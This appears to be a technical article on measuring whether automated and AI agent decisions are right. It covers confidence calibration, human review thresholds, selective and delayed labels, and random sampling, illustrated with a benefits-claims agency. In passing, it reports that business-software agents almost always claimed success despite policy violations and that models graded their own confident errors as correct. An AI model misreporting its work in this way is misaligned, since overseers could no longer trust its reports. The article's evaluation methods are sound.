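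More data about the run doesn't necessarily help much in telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a small statistical model on 48 features of an agent's token probabilities across its whole run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the trained model's ECE was 0.031, against 0.656 for the agent's stated confidence, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644.

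### Confidence partway through a task

Operators would like to stop a failing agent before it has taken dozens of steps. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether an agent's confidence gives enough warning. The study used five open-weight models, because it needed their token probabilities. The questions came from three research benchmarks: 200 from BrowseComp, which require persistent web searching; 289 from its Chinese counterpart; and 157 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted each question eight times, for nearly 26,000 runs in total. An agent could make up to 80 searches and page visits per run, and it stated its confidence with each one.

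Stated confidence reached a mean AUROC of 0.85 at completion across the 15 model-benchmark pairs. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the four token-probability measures exceeded 0.60, and all five were still below 0.70 at 90% completion. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined all five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

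The confidence scores were also far too high. Halfway through a run they averaged 77%, while only 31% of runs succeeded. By completion the average had dropped to 65%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.34. The final score is good for ranking runs, but it is too poorly calibrated for an operator to read as a probability of success.

Li and colleagues explain the weak early signal by path switching. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so a confidence stated before the switch refers to a search the agent has since dropped. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, reporting 70% and then 65% confidence. After two changes of direction, its confidence had fallen to 55%, but the new search led to the right man and the run ended at 95%.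 An operator who stopped every run that fell below 60% would have stopped this one just before it succeeded.

A search for phrases such as "try a different approach" missed about a quarter of the switches that human annotators found, but it still detected at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs. Before the last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15, and five steps after it the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. Hard questions cause more switching and might also make confidence less informative, which could explain the difference. But when easy, medium and hard questions were analyzed separately for one model, AUROC rose after the last switch in each group.

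The main prompt weakens the result somewhat because it measured confidence that the next step would retrieve useful information, rather than confidence that the final answer would be right. A prompt about the final answer produced the same trend, but it was tested with only one model on two benchmarks.

Programming agents gave earlier warning. On 89 command-line tasks, AUROC at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested, and switches were less common. Commands change files, which probably makes a line of work harder to abandon than a search. A claims agent does some of both, since it looks up documents and then writes to the ledger. The agency could record the agent's confidence between the last lookup and the ledger entry, when the agent has settled on an answer but before anyone has received a letter.

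A system's log may show signs of trouble earlier than its stated confidence does. In a small test on BrowseComp, Li and colleagues had a second model check the log for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the second model's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. By the end, stated confidence did better, at 0.93 compared with 0.81.

### What affects stated confidence

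The AUROC of 0.85 at completion is hard to reconcile with the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished code. Their study had only 100 tasks, so its intervals are wide, but feedback may explain much of the difference. By the end of a search, an agent can check whether it has found a page that fits every clue, whereas the reviewing agents in the programming study could read the code but not run it.

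A claims agent gets no warning from the payment ledger, and *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a similar lack of feedback in business software. The software returned an error for a wrong field name but accepted choices that broke company policy, and the agent almost always reported success.

The type of tool a model uses can raise or lower its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model without tools, with tools, and after training it to use them. They measured its mean confidence on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups.

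| Benchmark | Tool | Without tool | With tool | After training with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (factual questions) | Web search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA (factual questions) | Web search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code interpreter | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code interpreter | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute the increase to noise in search results and the decrease to the definite feedback from code. The lowest confidence figure in the table is still 0.859, even though all the answers were wrong. Results from one small model are weak evidence for a general rule, but an operator with complete logs can check its own system by comparing confidence on wrong decisions with and without each tool.

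Stated confidence may not be an estimate of correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. The models then chose whether to commit to each answer or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probabilities showed no reliable difference between the two predictions.

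Such a gap could arise even if stated confidence were an honest estimate of correctness, if models withdrew any answer whose estimate fell below some cut-off. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, the remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). The test is weaker for reasoning models because their uncertainty is spread over a long text, and token probabilities capture it less completely. If an agent states 95% confidence in a denial and also goes ahead without asking a clerk, the agency shouldn't count these as two independent signs that the denial is right.

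Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) gave a model with 7 billion parameters a reward that included the term 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the confidence stated at a step and Y is 1 if the whole task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is p, the expected value of this term is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². This is highest when c equals p, so exaggerating confidence lowers the expected reward.

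On recorded runs from three simulated environments, AUROC rose from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85. Some of this gain reflects simple clues, since a predictor using only the step number and output length did as well or better in two of the three environments. In live runs, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but Hathidara notes that much of the drop came from learning the base rate. Mean confidence fell from 0.475 to at most 0.163, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful runs. The model became better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but in the main live test it did not become measurably better at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task.

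An agency that rents its model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can use its own records. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues look up 50 past cases that resemble the current one and had a similar stated confidence, then calculate what share were right. They average that share with a new confidence estimate that the model gives after reading some of those cases. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps and failed runs often look successful, mean AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.86. The method needs outcomes from an independent source. An automated judge that agreed with the true outcomes 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit. When the model graded its own past cases, the results were worse than with no outcomes, because it graded its confident errors as correct.

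### When a good average hides a bad segment

Suppose the agency pools 1,000 decisions that all have a confidence of 90%, and 900 of them are right. The score looks perfectly calibrated. The agency then splits the decisions by the language of the claim.

| Segment | Decisions | Confidence | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority language | 900 | 90% | 846 | 94% |
| Minority language | 100 | 90% | 54 | 54% |
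| All | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% |

The minority-language segment accounts for a tenth of the decisions and 46 of the 100 errors. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.36, although the pool's is zero. Rescaling the pooled score can't fix this, because the pool's confidence already matches its accuracy. The agency would have to calibrate each segment separately, which requires labels from each. With only 100 decisions in the segment, its 54% accuracy is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

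### Sending uncertain cases to people

Operators often use confidence to decide which cases a person should see. The system acts on its own above a threshold and passes everything else to a reviewer. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, express the result as

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where R is the overall share of right decisions, c is the share that the system handles alone, a is its accuracy on those, and h is the accuracy of the reviewers on the rest. The calibration table supplies the values for the agency's 150,000 monthly denials. Assume that clerks are right 90% of the time.

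| Clerks decide denials scoring below | Cases for clerks | Errors clerks never see | Errors clerks make | Total errors | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 | 96.0% |
| 0.85 | 7,500 | 3,900 | 750 | 4,650 | 96.9% |
| 0.90 | 15,000 | 2,550 | 1,500 | 4,050 | 97.3% |
| 0.95 | 30,000 | 1,050 | 3,000 | 4,050 | 97.3% |
| All denials | 150,000 | 0 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 90.0% |

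Moving the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the clerks' work without reducing errors, because between those scores the system is right as often as the clerks. If clerks decided every denial, errors would more than double. With unlimited staff, the agency should set the threshold at the score where the system and the clerks are equally accurate. Here that would require 15,000 reviews a month, but the agency can manage only 5,000. If clerks review the 5,000 lowest-scoring denials, they will see about 1,400 errors, and the total number of errors will fall to about 5,100.

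The table assumes that clerks are equally good at every case. Chatrath and colleagues warn that the cases below a threshold may be harder than average, so an operator should measure h on those cases if possible. They set each threshold on one half of their cases and tested it on the other half, because testing it on the same cases would overstate how well it works.

Their test covered 16 systems and 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% for Sonnet 5. GLM-5.2 needed review of only 10.9% and reached 76.2% in the second half, but it failed because the lower confidence bound was about 72.5%. No one reviewed the cases in this study, and the figures that involve review assume that reviewers would be right 90% of the time.

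A confidence threshold also works only if the scores vary. The Gemini models reported 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values, and no threshold met the target without sending every case to review.

Even a well-chosen threshold catches only errors made with low confidence. In the agency's case, 1,050 wrong denials a month score above 0.95, including the one based on the misread payslip, which scored 0.97. That score was reasonable given the input, but the input was wrong.

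In experiments, confidence checks similarly miss some errors. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), accepting the 80% most confident answers cut the error rate from 7.3% to 2.6%, but the accepted answers still contained 25 of about 89 errors. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a fuller verification step that accepted 72% of cases, including about 564 of the 1,425 errors. With the track-record method of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, the least confident fifth of answers contained half of all errors, compared with 45% for stated confidence. In Li and colleagues' research tasks, flagging finished runs below 80% confidence would catch 46% of failures. Raising the threshold to 90% would catch 76%, but about one in eight flagged runs would be a success.

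Routing can also make unequal treatment worse. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that withholding low-confidence predictions raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gaps between groups. In some groups that were already worse off, high-confidence predictions were wrong more often than low-confidence ones, so accuracy for those groups fell as the system withheld more predictions. In the agency's pool of 1,000 decisions at 90% confidence, a threshold of 0.90 would let all 46 minority-language errors through.

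Checking the least confident cases first isn't always the best use of a reviewer's time. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an artificial benchmark in which half the answers were wrong and reviewers could check a fifth of them. Ranking by risk alone left 88% of the wrong answers uncorrected. Also accounting for an error's impact and how easily the available evidence could correct it reduced this to 72%, although reviewers saw about the same number of wrong answers.

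Routing also limits what the agency can learn. Clerks see only low-scoring denials, so the agency gets new labels only for the bottom of the calibration table, and the top row goes out of date. The agency would need to review some high-scoring denials at random to keep that row current.

### Average confidence on a dashboard

Mean confidence is a convenient alarm because a dashboard can plot it every hour without waiting for labels. If the agency's average drops from 0.95 to 0.90 overnight, something has changed in the claims, the model or the software, and an engineer should find out what.

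Average confidence is much less useful as a measure of quality. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex had an average confidence of 73% but succeeded on 35% of tasks. A fault can even raise the average. If the scanner misreads more payslips, the model denies more claims with near certainty, which makes the system appear to improve.

A better display would show the distribution of scores for each segment and model version, including the share at exactly 100%. Where labels exist, it would also show mean confidence beside the share of correct decisions. For the 1,000 decisions made at 90% confidence, the minority-language row would show a mean confidence of 90% and 54% of decisions correct.

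## Finding out whether decisions were right

Clerks had already established the right answers for the 1,000 denials used in the claims example's calibration table. Most decisions never get such an answer. The outcome label may come months later, exist only for decisions that went one way, or record an event that the decision itself changed.

Labels also differ in what they measure. An appeal panel judges a decision on its merits, while a loan default is an event that happens afterwards. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because outcomes depend partly on chance. If a lender approves 100 borrowers who each have a 95% chance of repaying, about five will default even though the lender misjudged nobody. Defaults are therefore better evidence about a lender's decisions across a thousand loans than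 about any single decision.

### Late labels

The agency allows 90 days for an appeal. Suppose claimants appeal 4,000 of May's 150,000 denials, and the panel eventually overturns 1,800 of those 4,000, or 45%. By the end of June it has ruled on only 500 and overturned 350, or 70%, because it can correct plain mistakes in minutes but needs weeks to settle disputed facts. A manager who compares May's 70% with February's final 45% will wrongly conclude that decisions got worse. A fairer comparison would use only rulings made within 30 days of each denial, for both months.

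In many fields, it takes time to find out whether a decision was right. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the examples of fraud, which may come to light only when a customer reports it, and loan default, which happens months after the lending decision. Engineers tend to watch the input data for changes while they wait, but such changes are only weakly related to losses in accuracy. For example, a slightly out-of-date value might reduce accuracy much more than a failed database join that empties a whole group of other columns.

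### Labels for only some decisions

Labels are selective when the decision determines whether anyone can see the outcome. A lender learns whether the applicants it accepts repay, but not whether those it refuses would have. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) used data from Kreditech, a German lender that had granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. These borrowers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of the 39,579 applicants Kreditech had accepted in the usual way.

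A scoring model looks better than it is when a lender tests it only on accepted applicants, because the lender has already rejected those who seemed riskiest. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in a simulation. Tests on accepted applicants predicted that about 1.4% of loans would go bad, but about 21% did when the model chose from a representative set of new applicants.

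In hiring, nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have done the job. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) cites an investigation of 18 vendors of hiring assessments, which found that only one had published validation studies. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have studied this problem of missing outcomes since at least 1983 under the name of verification bias. If doctors order the definitive test only for patients who already look ill, they can't tell how many ill patients the first test missed.

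*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but stay hidden from labels that are never created. A denied housing claim was either payable or not on the day of the decision, so the agency can still find out which, but a refused loan never produces a repayment record.

Appeals give the agency labels for only 4,000 of May's denials. This example assumes that the appeal panel is always right. If the agency assumes nothing about the other 146,000 denials, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 1,800 to 147,800. It could instead assume that labels are missing at random, meaning that among denials of claims with the same recorded features, those with labels are as likely to be wrong as those without. In the simplest version, which uses no features, the 45% error rate among labelled denials would apply to all denials, making 67,500 of them wrong.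 The true number in the example is 6,000. Labels are not missing at random here, because people appeal when they think they have a case.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, examine what a regulator can conclude with and without that assumption. Even without it, they can sometimes identify an alternative algorithm that is more accurate for both of two groups and no less fair, on certain measures of accuracy and fairness, whatever the missing labels are. They also warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate true accuracy. A developer could therefore document an "appropriate" level of accuracy, as the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, when the true level is lower.

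### Decisions that change the outcome

Some hospitals use software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, TREWS, which estimates the chance that a patient will go into septic shock under standard care. Its alerts led doctors to order antibiotics sooner and more often. If the antibiotics prevent shock, the alert looks like a false alarm.

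Suppose a hospital's system issues alerts for 1,000 patients, 300 of whom would go into shock under standard care, so the alerts are right 30% of the time. Doctors give extra treatment to 800 of the patients, including 270 of the 300, and prevent shock in 180 of them. The hospital then sees 120 cases of shock, so the alerts appear to be right only 12% of the time. Counting only the 200 patients who got no extra treatment still gives too low a figure, 30 cases or 15%, because the doctors were good at picking out those who needed help.

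However, a low hit rate doesn't prove that treatment worked. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite an outside evaluation which found that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while issuing alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. They argue that evaluators should treat such a system as an intervention and measure its effect on doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes as well as the accuracy of its predictions.

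Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors limited life support or another fatal event intervened, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts a poor outcome, the patient's death will seem to confirm the prediction. Something similar could happen at the claims agency. If a wrongly denied claimant loses the flat, a later check will find nobody at that address entitled to housing support.

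### Why unlabelled data are not enough

With labels this scarce, operators would like to estimate accuracy from the inputs and outputs alone. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this requires an assumption about what has changed. Let p_s(x, y) be the joint distribution of cases and right answers in the old, labelled data, and let p_t(x) be the distribution of new cases. Even an analyst who knows both exactly needs a further assumption that determines p_t(y | x), the probability that each answer is right for a given new case, to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new cases. An analyst who knew p_t(y | x) would also know the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier.

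For example, suppose a thousand new claims each contain a payslip for 2,600, just over the income limit of 2,500, and the system denies them all. If the claimants really earn 2,600, every denial is right. But if they work for a large employer that now includes 200 of travel expenses in the payslip total, every denial is wrong, because the rules don't count those expenses as income. The recorded inputs, outputs and confidence scores are identical in both cases, but accuracy is 100% in the first and 0% in the second.

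### What reweighting assumes

Reweighting estimates accuracy on new cases by weighting old, labelled cases so that their mix resembles the new one. Suppose a branch office denies every claim with a certain warning flag, such as an undeclared second address. In a labelled month, 220 of its 1,000 claims were flagged. In the new month, 390 claims are flagged, and the office has no labels yet.

| | Labelled month | New month, covariate shift | New month, label shift |
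|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and denied | 220 | 390 | 390 |
| Wrong denials among them | 40 | 71 | 30 |
| Unflagged and approved | 780 | 610 | 610 |
| Wrong approvals among them | 20 | 16 | 40 |
| Total errors | 60 | 87 | 70 |

Under covariate shift, there are more flagged claims, but each is as likely to be payable as before. The analyst weights each old flagged claim by 390/220, or 1.77, so the 40 wrong denials count as 71. Under label shift, more unpayable claims are coming in, but payable and unpayable claims are each flagged at the same rate as before. Unpayable claims must have risen from 200 to 400 to account for the extra flags. The analyst weights each old payable claim by 600/800, or 0.75, so the 40 wrong denials count as 30.

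The same inputs are therefore consistent with either 71 or 30 wrong denials, and the office cannot tell from the unlabelled data which number is right. Garg and colleagues use a continuous version of this example to show that any method that is right under one kind of shift is wrong under the other. Reweighting for covariate shift also requires that every kind of new case appeared among the old ones, because changing the weights on old claims cannot account for a type of claim the office has never seen.

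Leest and colleagues tested what happens when an analyst assumes the wrong cause of a change in the data. Their model predicted which customers of a music streaming service would stop renewing. In one scenario, more customers were inactive. In another, customers behaved as before, but a failed database join recorded zero activity for a random half of them. They compared reweighting with optimal transport, which assumes that only the recording has changed, so it pairs each new record with an old one and copies the old record's label. The figures are average errors in estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

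| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording (failed join) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held but was worse than doing nothing when it didn't. When both changes happened at once, the analyst would have done better to keep the old score. Leest and colleagues propose recording faults in the data pipeline as they occur and reproducing them on labelled data. An agency that logs its scanner version for every claim could reproduce the missing decimal points this way.

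### What confidence-based estimates assume

The simplest confidence-based method uses mean confidence as the estimate of accuracy, which works only if the scores are calibrated on the new cases. Garg and colleagues proposed a more robust method, average thresholded confidence. The analyst finds the score below which the share of labelled cases equals their known error rate, then uses the share of new cases below that score as the estimated error rate. In the calibration table, 40 of 1,000 denials were wrong, and the 40 lowest scores were below about 0.84. If 90 of the next 1,000 denials score below 0.84, the estimated error rate is 9%. The method doesn't require calibrated scores, but it assumes that the share of new cases below the threshold still matches the error rate.

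On image and text benchmarks, estimates from thresholded confidence were typically two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. All the methods did worse on subpopulations that were absent from the training data. On one set of animal pictures, the average error of thresholded confidence's estimates rose from 4.2 percentage points to 11.4. A claims agency would face the same problem when people start to file in a language that was rare in the system's training data.

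*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) improves the estimates by correcting confidence separately for each class, because a single correction can hide large errors in a rare class. For the agency, this would mean one correction for approvals and another for denials. Both would still come from old data, and the estimates would still depend on the same assumptions.

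*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) blends the deployed model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model, then measures how closely the deployed model agrees with the blend. This reduced estimation errors across many datasets, but it wouldn't expose a mistake that both models make, such as relying on the faulty scanner's income figure of 214,050.

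*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an estimator on earlier batches of labelled cases and adapts it with a small new batch, so it still depends on labels. Results from Garg and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that lessons from old shifts carry over to new ones. When they tuned an older estimator on labelled shifts, its average error on unfamiliar subpopulations fell from 24.4 points to 13.3, but thresholded confidence had an average error of 10.2 without such tuning. These estimates are useful as early warnings, but the agency has to collect labels to find out how many denials are wrong.

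### Following up a random sample

If a claim has a right answer that the agency doesn't know, the agency can pick denials at random and find the answer for each, whether or not the claimant appealed. Clerks might reread the file, phone the claimant or ask the employer for a payslip. Random selection avoids the bias of checking only the cases where someone complained.

Missing replies can bring the bias back. Suppose the agency samples 1,500 denials, manages to check 1,200, and finds that 48 of those were wrong. The error rate among the checked denials is 4%, but the rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 3.2%, if the other 300 were all correct, to 23.2%, if they were all wrong. People who have moved or can't read the letter may be harder to reach and more likely to have been wrongly denied. The agency would do better to sample 500 claims and pursue every one than to send 1,500 letters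 and count the replies.

### Surrogate labels

A surrogate label stands in for an outcome that is late or unobservable. The agency might treat a denial as wrong if the claimant sends a corrected document within 14 days. Suppose this happens after 60% of wrong denials and 2% of right ones. Among 150,000 denials, the surrogate flags 3,600 of the 6,000 wrong ones and 2,880 of the 144,000 right ones. The total of 6,480 is close to the truth only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the agency has measured both rates on cases with real labels, it can correct for them:

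true error rate = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

where s is the share of wrong denials that the surrogate flags and f is the share of right ones. Here the result is (0.0432 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.04. But if f rises to 4%, perhaps because a new letter asks everyone to resend their documents, the formula with the old rates gives 7.3%. The error rate would seem to have almost doubled although the system hadn't changed. The agency therefore has to keep checking the surrogate against real labels.

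Sometimes there is no known outcome to check a prediction against. For the cardiac arrest patients, Shen and colleagues asked three to five experts per case to estimate the chance of recovery if treatment had continued, and treated these estimates as beliefs rather than true outcomes. Models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well gave quite different probabilities for patients whose outcomes were unknown. When Shen and colleagues trained their own model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on the known cases. A hospital that tested only on known outcomes would see this drop in accuracy, but not the closer agreement with the experts or the differences between models on the other patients.

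Assuming that every rejected case would have turned out badly is a convenient but poor substitute for knowing the outcomes. Kozodoi and colleagues could test this assumption because the lender Monedo had approved some loans at random. A scoring model trained on the assumption had an AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks cases, of 0.67, compared with 0.80 for a model trained without rejected applicants.

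Filling in the missing outcomes with careful guesses made evaluation much more accurate. Kozodoi and colleagues repeatedly assigned each refused applicant a random outcome, drawn using that applicant's estimated probability of default. Their estimate of AUROC was off by 0.011, compared with 0.123 for an estimate from accepted applicants alone. Reweighting the accepted applicants gave an error of 0.128, so it didn't help on this measure, though it helped slightly on two of the four measures tested.

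### Randomised exceptions

If an outcome occurs only after a favourable decision, the operator can make some favourable decisions at random. In the agency's case, the system decides each claim as usual and logs the intended decision. When that decision is a denial, the software pays the claim anyway with a probability of 1%. Over a month, this produces 1,500 exceptions among 150,000 intended denials. Investigators check all 1,500 claims without seeing the system's score and find that 60 were valid.

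Each exception represents 100 intended denials, so the 60 valid claims among the exceptions give an estimate of 6,000 wrong denials. The count of 60 would vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(1,500 × 0.04 × 0.96), or 7.6. Multiplying that by 100 and doubling it for a 95% range gives an uncertainty of about 1,500 either way. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many exceptions. The estimate describes what the system would have done without the exceptions, since the 60 valid claimants did get their money.

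The agency could investigate many claims without paying them. Paying helps when the evidence appears only after the claim is paid, such as a landlord's receipt for the rent, or when claimants have no reason to cooperate with an agency that has just rejected them.

Exceptions need not all have the same probability. The general formula, called inverse-probability weighting, is

estimated wrong denials = Σ Rᵢ × Vᵢ / pᵢ

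where the sum runs over all intended denials, Rᵢ is 1 if claim i became an exception and 0 otherwise, Vᵢ is 1 if the claim is valid, and pᵢ is the probability that the claim would become an exception. On average Rᵢ / pᵢ equals 1, so each wrong denial counts once. The formula fails for any claim whose pᵢ is zero. The probabilities come from the agency's log.

Suppose the agency saves money by making most exceptions for small claims. It pays 1.4% of 100,000 small claims and 0.2% of 50,000 large ones, again 1,500 in all. Investigators find 70 valid small claims and two valid large ones. The estimate is 70 / 0.014 + 2 / 0.002 = 5,000 + 1,000 = 6,000. Without the weights, the agency would have scaled the 72 valid claims up to 7,200. But one more valid large claim would raise the weighted estimate by 500, so the overall uncertainty grows to about 1,800.

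Analysts can also apply the formula to decisions that weren't randomised, by estimating the probabilities from past records. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, did this for a large company that learned whether applicants were worth hiring only by interviewing them. They estimated that the company would eventually hire 32% of the applicants a conventional model chose, compared with 10% of those its recruiters chose. The estimate assumes that recruiters didn't select on anything missing from the data, which is plausible because they saw little more than the résumé.

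The company happened to assign applicants to screeners at random, so Li and colleagues could test that assumption. Applicants who passed a strict screener did no better than those who passed a lenient one, which suggests that the screeners weren't using hidden information to pick better people. Random assignment gives an operator useful evidence without any extra exceptions.

Their study also tested a model designed to favour applicants whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. The company would hire an estimated 27% of those interviewed. Black and Hispanic applicants would make up 24.3% of interviewees, up from 9.4%, compared with 4.2% under the conventional model. Interviewing applicants with uncertain predictions produces labels where the company has fewest. But a rule that always picks the applicant with the most uncertain prediction involves no randomness, so it doesn't supply the known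 probabilities that the formula requires.

### When exceptions are ethical

The agency's exceptions are fairly easy to defend because they give people money that the system would have refused. At an average of 500 per claim, the 1,440 invalid payments would cost the public 720,000 a month, and a public agency may need legal authority to make them. The agency should also promise not to reclaim the money, or its test would leave people in debt. It can look for wrong approvals by investigating a random sample of paid claims without withholding any payments, so it shouldn't deny claims at random.

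Approving loan applicants at random is less clearly good for them, since those who can't repay may end up worse off. Releasing defendants at random before trial could endanger other people, and detaining them at random would be indefensible.

In hospitals, an exception may leave a patient without a warning. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes hold-out sets, groups of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts, and notes that they are difficult to use for models of readmission or death. A hold-out set is easiest to justify while doctors are unsure whether the alerts help. Once there is good evidence that alerts save lives, as there is for TREWS, withholding them to get cleaner data would be very hard to defend.

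### Monitoring when treatment changes the outcome

In 2022, Feng and colleagues began a line of work on monitoring without withholding treatment. They examined when a hospital can watch only untreated patients and still notice that its model has deteriorated. Simply counting the model's errors among these patients is misleading, because doctors leave the lower-risk patients untreated. Feng and colleagues instead follow outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk, and show that this is valid under either of two conditions.

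One condition is that, among patients with the same prediction and other recorded information, the choice of treatment is unrelated to who would fall ill without it. The other condition allows doctors to use information that the hospital doesn't record, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. In the sepsis example, 15% of untreated patients went into shock, while 30% of all alerted patients would have done so under standard care. If the untreated rate later falls to 10% and the gap is still 15 points, the true rate has fallen from 30% to 25%. The hospital can detect this change without ever learning either true rate. The study's control chart uses this approach and raises an alarm when accumulated deviations pass a limit.

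In simulations, doctors' trust in the model could make changes harder to detect. When doctors treated nearly everyone above 50% predicted risk, changes concentrated among high-risk patients took much longer to detect, because hardly any of those patients were left untreated. If doctors notice the deterioration themselves and start to rely on other signs, the bias is no longer constant, which reduced the chance of detection by 30% in the worst simulated case.

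Randomising treatment doesn't always speed up detection. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulated a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital, in a setting where doctors could book a follow-up appointment. Random assignment led to earlier alarms when the change affected patients with an appointment, the less common choice. When the change affected patients without one, alarms came later because randomisation had reduced the number of those patients. A method that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the fastest of all and sometimes among the slowest.

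Other researchers test whether predictions affect outcomes in the first place. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign predictions at random before anyone deploys a model, then compare the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcome occurs with probability a₀ after one prediction and a₁ after the other, the minimum number of cases per group in their simplest model is

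N = 3.841 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] / [2(a₀ − a₁)²]

where 3.841 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. With outcome rates of 30% and 20%, N is about 144. With 30% and 29%, it is about 16,000. Both figures are optimistic, because a test of exactly that size would miss the effect about half the time.

Gower-Winter and Krempl also applied the test to a fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random. Position had a tiny effect on clicks in the men's data, and the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. The test can also miss effects that run in opposite directions for different people, and it doesn't account for late outcomes. They conclude that when a subtle effect matters and randomising enough cases would be too costly or unethical, it may be inappropriate to deploy a model unless another method can detect the effect.

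## Choosing which decisions to review

The agency's clerks can review 5,000 of its 1,000,000 monthly decisions, and what the agency learns depends on which ones they read. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes finding as many failures as possible from estimating how often they occur. A sample that serves one aim can be useless for the other. If the clerks read the 5,000 denials with the lowest confidence scores, they will find about 1,400 wrong ones, but they won't know how many of the other 145,000 denials are wrong.

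### Random, stratified and risk-based samples

If a share e of denials is wrong and clerks review n of them at random, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(e × (1 − e) / n)

The table applies this to several ways of allocating the 5,000 reviews, assuming that 4% of all denials and 8% of denials in the minority-language segment are wrong.

| Plan | Denials reviewed | Minority-language denials | Wrong denials found | Margin, in points |
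|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from all decisions | 750 | 15 | 30 | 1.40 |
| Random, from denials only | 5,000 | 100 | 200 | 0.54 |
| 500 minority-language denials and 4,500 others | 5,000 | 500 | 216 | 0.56 |
| 2,500 denials scoring below 0.95 and 2,500 above | 5,000 | Varies | 434 | 0.41 |
| The 5,000 lowest-scoring denials | 5,000 | Varies | 1,400 | No estimate |

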